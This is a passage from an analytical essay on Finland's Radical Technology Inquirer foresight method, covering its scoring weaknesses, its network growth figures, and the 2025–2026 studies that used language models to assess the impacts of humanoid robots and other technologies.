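The multiplication is also open to question. The maturity levels are in a clear order, but nothing in their definitions makes level 6 twice as mature as level 3. Linturi and colleagues could just as well have numbered them from 2 to 8. Environment scanning would then have 93 × 8 = 744 points and AI performing local work 159 × 5 = 795, so the two would change places without any new evidence. Linturi and colleagues don't address this directly. They say that the order is "merely indicative" because the scoring is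 coarse, and that individual scores may be inaccurate but are good enough to compare 100 technologies. This is fair for the gap between neural networks and the rest, but the ranking carries almost no information about which of two neighbouring technologies should be higher.

The scores also leave out the steps between 2018 and 2037, including early choices that may close off later ones. Linturi and Kuusi reply that each entry covers several alternative solutions, so lawmakers can prepare for driverless cars without knowing which sensor will win. They concede that the omission weakens the links between technologies and networks and makes it harder to judge which investments are urgent. They suggest a possible remedy, a model by Kuusi and Martin Meyer that traces how one discovery leads to others, finds new applications or replaces another technology. Kuusi and Meyer have used patent applications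 to apply the model to carbon nanotubes and cellulosic ethanol, but extending it to 100 technologies would be a large task.

Few people outside the project seem to have examined the 2018 scoring in print. Ahlqvist (2019), in *Tulevaisuuden sosioteknisiä vastakkainasetteluja* ("Socio-technical confrontations of the future"), comes closest, although he co-wrote the first edition and the Committee commissioned his report. He used the 2018 material to study the conflicts around new technologies. He argues that people use technical systems to satisfy, shape and create needs, and that doing so is a political act. He also objects to treating politics as rational administration and engineering-style optimisation. This bears on the Inquirer, whose scores measure how well a technology serves a goal that the authors set in advance.

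*Technological Excellence Requires Human and Social Context* (2026) raises a related objection to foresight in general, that expectations can fulfil themselves by attracting investment and shaping regulation. If a parliament removes legal obstacles for the technologies at the top of a list, their later success is partly a result of the list. The Committee would welcome this, but it would make the forecast harder to check.

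Outside evidence on the choice of technologies is more favourable, though indirect. *Cosmos 1.0* (2025) used data from Wikipedia and Wikidata to compile a list of 100 emerging technologies. The list included 37 of the 40 on an OECD list that drew on foresight from Finland, several other countries and the European Commission. However, the OECD list predates the 2018 edition, and agreement between lists mainly shows that people are discussing the same technologies, which is not evidence about the scores.

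### Which networks changed fastest

Linturi and colleagues also added up the anticipated value of all 100 technologies within each network and compared the total with the 2013 total. They expressed growth as 10 × log₁₀(2018 total ÷ 2013 total), so a value of 3 means the total roughly doubled and a value of 10 would mean it grew tenfold.

| Network | Value | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger transport | 6.7 | 4.7-fold |
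| Logistics | 6.3 | 4.3-fold |
| Work and income | 5.9 | 3.9-fold |
| Automation of work | 5.8 | 3.8-fold |
| Health care | 2.6 | 1.8-fold |
| Energy supply | 2.3 | 1.7-fold |
| Proficiency and its proof | 1.0 | 1.3-fold |
| Redressing disabilities | 0.8 | 1.2-fold |

Linturi and Kuusi conclude that the challenger regimes were advancing fastest in transport and work, and slowest in education and in help for disabled people. They consider the two editions "sufficiently comparable" at the level of networks.

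All 20 networks grew between 2013 and 2018, but the size of the growth is doubtful because some of it may come from the new scoring rules. In 2013, a product on a growing market received 4 points for maturity, plus up to 3.5 from the other factors. In 2018, it received 6 or 7 points with no additions. The new time measure and the new conditions for 10 and 20 points also changed the impact scores.

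The order of the networks is more reliable. If the new rules had raised every total by the same proportion, they would have added the same amount to every value and left the order unchanged. But Linturi and Kuusi also revised the networks and technologies, which affected some networks more than others. "Work and income" and "Automation of work", two of the four fastest, have no obvious counterpart in the list of 2013 networks that Vasamo reproduces. Transport, education and help for disabled people do have counterparts, so the contrast between them is more believable.

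Even for transport, part of the growth could come from how the authors divided the technologies into entries. In 2018, autonomous cars, environment scanning and real-time 3D modelling each got 20 points in both transport networks, although all three largely depend on the same development. Several such entries give a network a high total, and splitting an entry can raise that total further.

Linturi and colleagues blame the slowest networks on entrenched power structures in education and weak investment in technology for disabled people. Both explanations are plausible, but the data don't establish either. The comparison shows only that the evaluators' expectations rose less for these networks. The impact scores measure potential benefits rather than resistance, and the single maturity level cannot show whether investors neglected one particular network.

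Linturi and Kuusi were surprised, and somewhat alarmed, that they could define a plausible challenger regime with advancing technologies in all 20 networks. They saw this as a reason for others to examine the method critically, and they asked whether institutions could keep up if change did come so broadly.

### How the results were used

The City of Helsinki used the report as a source for long-term planning, and Finland's photonics industry drew on it to analyze its own future. Experts cited it in parliamentary hearings, and the Committee referred to it in many of its statements. Linturi and colleagues disclose that two of the article's four authors, Höyssä and Vähämäki, helped draft those statements. The Committee's citations therefore show that it used the results in its work, but not that the results persuaded anyone new.

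The Committee did not treat the ranking as a list of things to promote. In the foreword to Ahlqvist's report, it reminded readers that every transformation has losers, whose property or infrastructure may lose value. In a statement on the European Commission's AI policy, it also proposed an ethical assessment for every EU project on AI.

Three further studies applied the framework to narrower subjects. The 2020 report on genetic engineering began when Finland's Board for Gene Technology asked whether the Committee had considered the field since 2018. *Pandemic technologies* (Linturi, 2020) ranked the networks by how much technology had mattered during the COVID-19 pandemic. Health care came first, then work and income, then exchange.

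The most ambitious application was Linturi's *Towards a Better Future* (2021). He imagined each challenger regime as a well-regulated part of ordinary life and assessed how it would affect each of the United Nations' 17 sustainable development goals. Learning came first with 4.18 points, ahead of energy and acquiring information with 3.88 each. Learning therefore had the most to offer these goals, but education had been one of the slowest networks to progress in the 2013–2018 comparison.

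In its foreword to Linturi's report, the Committee describes the challenger regime for work and income as one with more self-sufficiency, sharing and very small businesses. Cheap solar power, 3D printers and online platforms could help people in poor regions make a living, which supports the goal of ending poverty. But people who depend less on jobs and tax-funded safety nets have less direct reason to care about common rules or the environment beyond their own surroundings. Linturi judged the net effect on poverty positive, but the regime scored only 1.35, and the Committee called it the most controversial of the 20 for sustainable development.

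This argument is more useful to a legislator than the score because it shows what policy would have to protect. The scoring also favors breadth, as the original method did. The UN goal of affordable, clean energy scored rather low despite rapid progress in renewables, because few other kinds of technology support it.

### Three of the leading technologies in late 2026

According to Parliament's summary in Inter-American Dialogue's *Societal Transformations 2018 to 2037*, several of the technologies will each have more impact by 2037 than the internet and smartphones. Almost halfway through the period, three of the top ten have fared quite differently.

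Neural networks deserved their first place. The language models behind ChatGPT and its rivals are neural networks, and people use them to find information, write software and do office work. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT in October 2025, about a tenth of the world's population. That alone roughly meets the weekly threshold for a high score in acquiring information. Björkroth and colleagues used generative AI to produce the Inquirer's 2026 edition. The 2018 ranking was less accurate about the form the technology would take, since it placed conversational and writing robots 17th. A broad entry such as "neural networks and deep learning" is also easier to get right than a particular product.

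Autonomous cars have advanced, but the regime they belong to has not yet taken over anywhere. Waymo sells driverless rides in several American cities, and Baidu runs a similar service in China. On the 2018 scale, this looks like a move from level 5 to level 6. Humans still drive on the great majority of car journeys, and driverless services are far from affecting one person in ten every week. The 2018 forecast runs to 2037, which makes it harder to fault than the 2013 forecast that autonomous cars would be in mass production by 2020.

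Sharing-economy platforms were already at level 6 in 2018, and companies such as Uber and Airbnb have since become ordinary parts of transport and travel. But their success has not brought the decentralised economy of the challenger regimes much closer. A few large companies control the platforms and set many of the terms. Governments and courts have also moved some platform work back towards salaried employment, the dominant regime. In 2025, Finland's Supreme Administrative Court ruled that couriers for the delivery company Wolt were employees, not entrepreneurs. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to introduce, by December 2026, a legal presumption that platform workers are employees if a company directs and controls them.

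## The AI-assisted studies of 2025 and 2026

In 2022, the developers of the Inquirer still rejected AI for their work because they considered it weak at understanding social needs. Two years later, the Committee commissioned a trial of it. Large language models, which produce text in response to written instructions, had improved greatly by then, and they might solve two problems with the method. A full round took so much labour that nobody had updated the 100 technologies since 2018, and identifying effects on society depended heavily on Linturi. Björkroth and colleagues call this combination the method's most significant weakness. The Committee also hoped to pass Linturi's expertise on to a research institution, and a group at the University of Turku took on the project with him.

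The group's pilot study, published in May 2025, covered a single technology, humanoid robots, which walk and have hands that can use tools made for people. Rough scoring had already suggested that these robots were maturing quickly and would have wide effects. EPTA's *AI-assisted technology foresight* adds that if one robot learns a skill and uploads it, every robot on the same network could acquire it, so skills could spread around the world very fast. The researchers required the AI to produce analyses at least as good as those of 2018, with less human work.

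### How the pilot divided the work

Two researchers gathered facts about eleven robot projects, nearly all American or Chinese, from news, company websites and technical documents. They did this without AI because they wanted to understand the field themselves and would have had to check everything an AI found anyway. The robots typically weighed 65–80 kg, could carry 5–20 kg and ran for two to eight hours on a charge. Hands were a major bottleneck, since they account for about half of a humanoid robot's mechanical complexity.

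Linturi then described the robot he expected in the late 2030s. It would cost €20,000–30,000, use human tools, converse, work outdoors and learn by imitation. A language model had condensed descriptions of the networks from the 2018 report, and the team combined Linturi's text with one of these descriptions at a time.

The condensing took several attempts because the model kept mixing goals with values. In an early version, the goal of passenger transport was to move people "safely and reliably", although safety is a moderating value. The corrected goal was to move people from one place to another. The model also expanded the four values of the 2018 text to seven by adding efficiency, environmental responsibility and accessibility. These additions have some basis in the original, but they changed the criteria for the next step.

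That step was to find the weak signals. Björkroth and colleagues call their approach "intelligent creative tension". An open question about the future of robots tends to produce the most common answers. Asking a model to connect the abilities of a robot with the goals and values of a particular network leads it to less obvious ones. The team did this three times for each network and started a new conversation each time, so that earlier answers would not influence later ones unintentionally. For passenger transport, the results were as follows:

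| Pass | Model | What the prompt asked for | Signals | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT o1 (OpenAI) | Ways the robots could promote the network's goal and values | 8 | Fewer driving errors, help for passengers with limited mobility |
| 2 | GPT o1 | The same | 9 | Help around the clock, upkeep of shared fleets and chargers |
| 3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Whatever the first two passes had missed, especially harm and risk | 28 | Lost driving jobs, robots hijacked for human trafficking, robot-free transport zones |

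Finally, Claude gave each network an impact score, using the criteria from 2018. Power structures, the network concerned with how society and its organisations make decisions, got 10 points out of 20. Claude estimated that the robots would bring benefits of over €1 billion a year in a society of five million people, through lower administrative costs, wider participation in decisions and several other changes. It also estimated that they would affect hundreds of thousands of people every week. It didn't give 20 points because other digital technologies could bring about similar changes without a physical body.

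This follows the criteria for the top score. The monetary estimate is less convincing. Claude listed five sources of benefit but put no sum on any of them, and if ordinary software could provide most of the benefits, most of the billion should not count as an effect of robots. Björkroth and colleagues say that such estimates should indicate a direction rather than a precise amount, but the difference between 5 and 10 points depends partly on this estimate.

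### What the pilot anticipated

Björkroth and colleagues expect humanoid robots to significantly change all 20 networks over the next 5 to 20 years, starting with manufacturing and logistics. The signals in manufacturing included mass unemployment among less-skilled workers, but also better products and more local production. Those in remote impact, the network for acting at a distance, included robots that stand in for absent people, emotional attachment to these robots, and anonymous crime.

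A common theme was a growing divide between people with and without access to robots. The authors expect robots to strengthen several challenger regimes, including remote work, the sharing economy and decentralised production. But in their policy section they warn that a few robot owners could become gatekeepers and concentrate wealth. Both could happen at once, as they did with sharing-economy platforms.

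The policy section says that if robots replace paid work, social security will lose contributions just as more people need it. It recommends that Finland start building expertise in using robots and developing applications for them, and notes that the country trained electronics engineers before it had an electronics industry.

The authors put humanoid robots at maturity level 5, up from level 3 in 2018. Developers had moved from laboratory prototypes to well-funded work on production models. If the impact scores stayed the same, this change would raise a technology's anticipated total value by two thirds. The first humanoid robots were already on sale, but the maturity level refers to a robot with all the abilities in Linturi's description.

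The models in the pilot were told to assume a capable and affordable robot, so their answers are at best evidence about what would follow if such a robot existed, not evidence that it will exist. Yet the authors write that their analysis shows robots "will revolutionize most value networks in the coming decades". The evidence for that has to come from the survey of the eleven projects, which is more cautious. It notes that the companies' target prices assume sales in the millions and that some impressive demonstrations relied on people controlling or teaching the robot remotely.

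### Whether the models matched the experts

The authors' main finding about the method is that carefully guided AI identified effects more comprehensively than experts had in earlier editions. They also found its impact scores "almost consistent" with their own judgement. They conclude that AI can do work that requires creativity and deliberation, and can evaluate the ideas it produces.

The comparison of breadth is unfair. In 2018, Linturi and Kuusi worked through 2,000 pairings and wrote at most one sentence for each, while the models in the pilot went over just 20 pairings three times each. Experts who could concentrate on one technology would also have produced longer lists. In their conclusions, Björkroth and colleagues make the more modest and much more believable claim that the result was better than the same resources could have achieved without AI.

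The lists also contain less than their length suggests. Several of the 45 signals for passenger transport are near duplicates, such as the two about maintaining infrastructure. Others have little to do with transport. Electronic waste and new social classes based on robot ownership, for example, appear under both transport and manufacturing. Because these are effects of robots in general, a legislator needs to read about them only once.

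The early passes produced almost nothing but benefits. Björkroth and colleagues suggest that GPT may be less likely than Claude to discuss harm unless asked, but they acknowledge that they hadn't asked it to. The first two prompts were about how robots could promote the network's goal, and only Claude received the prompt about risks. The pilot therefore can't show whether the difference came from the models or the prompts. Giving both models both kinds of prompt would have settled this with little extra work.

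The agreement on scores has a similar weakness. Claude at first tended to add up points for different kinds of effect when it should have judged the effect as a whole, so the team revised its instructions. That was sensible, but it makes the agreement less impressive, because researchers who adjust a prompt until the answers look right to them will naturally agree with those answers. EPTA describes the aim as prompts whose results are "credible and acceptable for the human analyst". The test would have been stronger if the researchers had written down their own 20 scores before seeing Claude's and then published both sets.

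No stakeholders reviewed the pilot. The team checked the output in its own workshops and deliberately kept some doubtful signals so that readers could judge what the models had produced. That was reasonable for an experiment, but other errors remained by accident. A passage on how quickly cars spread places a Polish cavalry charge against German tanks in the First World War. There was no independent Polish state for nearly all of that war, and the story is a myth about the invasion of 1939. Claude also estimated that the first pass had contributed 25% of the transport signals, but the share in its own list was 8 out of 45, or 18%. Neither mistake affects the conclusions, but an outside reader might have caught both.

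The pilot covered only one technology, so it also did not test what is probably the hardest part of the scoring, keeping the scale consistent. Linturi and Kuusi had justified their large role in 2018 by the need for this consistency. The pilot produced no ranking and could not show whether a model would apply the same scale across 2,000 pairings, particularly if it scored them in separate conversations.

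The team goes much too far in suggesting that the capability it observed could open the way for AI as an "autonomous resource manager" in creative and changing situations. Twenty scores that the team itself checked are very weak evidence for handing over decisions about resources. The team more reasonably expects newer models to do better, since both models date from 2024 and their makers have replaced them several times. But better models would not fix the comparison with the experts, because its problems come from the design of the test.

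### The full edition of 2026

The pilot recommended updating all 100 technologies with AI, and Vähämäki proposed in his foreword doing so in 2026. The Committee also took advice from outside the project. In February 2025 it heard a statement by Suominen, an expert at VTT, titled *Artificial Intelligence in Foresight* (2025).

By then AI companies had introduced "deep research" tools, which search the web and compile reports with sources. Linturi and colleagues explain that these tools made it possible to use AI for scanning technology news as well as for assessing impacts. The new project used generative AI in most steps of the method and ended in May 2026. According to the minutes of an April meeting, *Pöytäkirja TuVP 18/2026 vp* (2026), the Committee for the Future planned the launch for 27 May.

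In the new edition, Björkroth and colleagues sort the 100 technologies into 12 groups and look ahead to 2045. A summary of about 90 pages covers the material twice. One part starts from the 20 networks and describes how their dominant and challenger regimes may change, while the other starts from the technologies and the bottlenecks they could remove. Over 2,000 pages of appendices give the detailed results, including a table of all the impacts, an entry for each technology with its sources and maturity level, and the anticipated effects on each network. They also include the scoring criteria and the team's reference descriptions of technologies and networks.

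The team seems to have changed how it looked for evidence. In 2018 it started with news links, whereas in 2026 it used these descriptions of the technologies to guide its search. This is more systematic because every technology gets its own search, whether or not it interests a Facebook group. But a search that starts from 100 descriptions is less likely to find something that fits none of them. The crowd had also missed things, as the gaps in the 2013 list showed.

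Björkroth and colleagues designed the appendices primarily for AI systems to read. They standardised the structure and wrote instructions that help a model find the relevant part without reading everything. Linturi used this material to build a public chatbot, RTI-GPT, which anyone with a free ChatGPT account could use when the report came out. Readers can also download the package and build their own version with a different model.

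This could make the Inquirer much more useful to a busy politician. A member of parliament working on rural transport could ask which technologies might replace a bus route and what obstacles they would face, and get an answer that draws on several networks and that few would find by reading 2,000 pages. The authors warn, however, that the quality of the answers varies between models even with identical data and instructions. At publication, free users had only the basic reasoning mode, which the authors consider sufficient for exploring the content but not for deeper analysis.

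Another risk is that a chatbot can mix the content of the appendices with general knowledge from its training and its own inferences, and readers may not be able to tell them apart. Anyone who wants to use a figure in a committee statement should therefore check it in the appendices first. Their standardised structure makes this fairly easy.

### What happens to transparency and participation

The developers had presented the 2018 method as transparent and participatory. AI affects these two claims differently.

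Transparency has improved in some ways. EPTA argues that the saved prompts and responses leave a transparent record of the process. The pilot's appendix, for example, reproduces the researcher's conversations with the models about passenger transport, including the instructions that went wrong. Readers of earlier editions could see the scores and the criteria but not the discussions behind them. Anyone can also download the 2026 material, whereas readers of the first edition had to request the spreadsheet.

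But a record of a model's inputs and outputs does not explain why it gave 10 points and not 5. Claude's written reasons for a score are useful for criticism, as the example of power structures shows, but they may not reflect how the model reached the score. Companies also withdraw old models, so outsiders may be unable to repeat the procedure exactly.

The amount of text is another obstacle. Björkroth and colleagues wrote in the pilot that researchers in a full study would remain responsible for filtering out false positives. This is harder to do properly when the output is larger. A full edition would contain 90,000 signals if every pairing produced as many as passenger transport did in the pilot. Reading them at one minute each would take one person 1,500 hours, or about 40 working weeks. The 2026 edition is much more compact, with roughly a page of appendix for each pairing, but checking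 its claims against their sources would still be a large job.

AI weakens the method more by reducing participation. The authors answer, in Vähämäki's words, that AI was "a catalyst, not a substitute" and that people made the decisions. Those people were responsible for the results, but they were the research team, whereas the 2018 edition had also drawn on the Facebook group and on experts in workshops. Losing the group probably matters less than losing the experts, because an AI search can cover more sources in more languages than the group could.

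The experts are harder to replace. A nurse or a bus operator can point out that the researchers have misunderstood how a network works, but a model is less likely to do so because it works from the researchers' own description. Björkroth and colleagues write that stakeholder discussions would probably reveal a serious misjudgement of scale, but the pilot left these discussions out.

Outsiders can stay involved without spending much time. In a 2026 exercise by the World Economic Forum, AI models nominated technologies, but a council of experts voted on which to include. The council met twice for 90 minutes, and members submitted their assessments anonymously. A similar panel could check a sample of the Inquirer's scores to show how far the models and experts disagree.

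AI has also reduced the method's dependence on Linturi less than the Committee hoped. He no longer has to think of every effect himself, and the Turku researchers have learned to run the process. But in the pilot he wrote the description of the robot, and the network descriptions came from the 2018 report, of which he was the main author. He now influences every result through the questions instead of the scores, which makes his influence harder to see.

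The chatbot offers a kind of participation only after the team has set the scores, so readers can question the results but not change them. The same is true of the morning coffee for newspaper editorial writers that the Committee for the Future planned before the launch, according to its *Pöytäkirja TuVP 20/2026 vp* (2026). The downloadable package may be more valuable for participation than either, because another research group could use the criteria and both sets of descriptions to score the technologies again with a different model or a panel of people. The group could then find out how much the ranking depends on who or what does the scoring.
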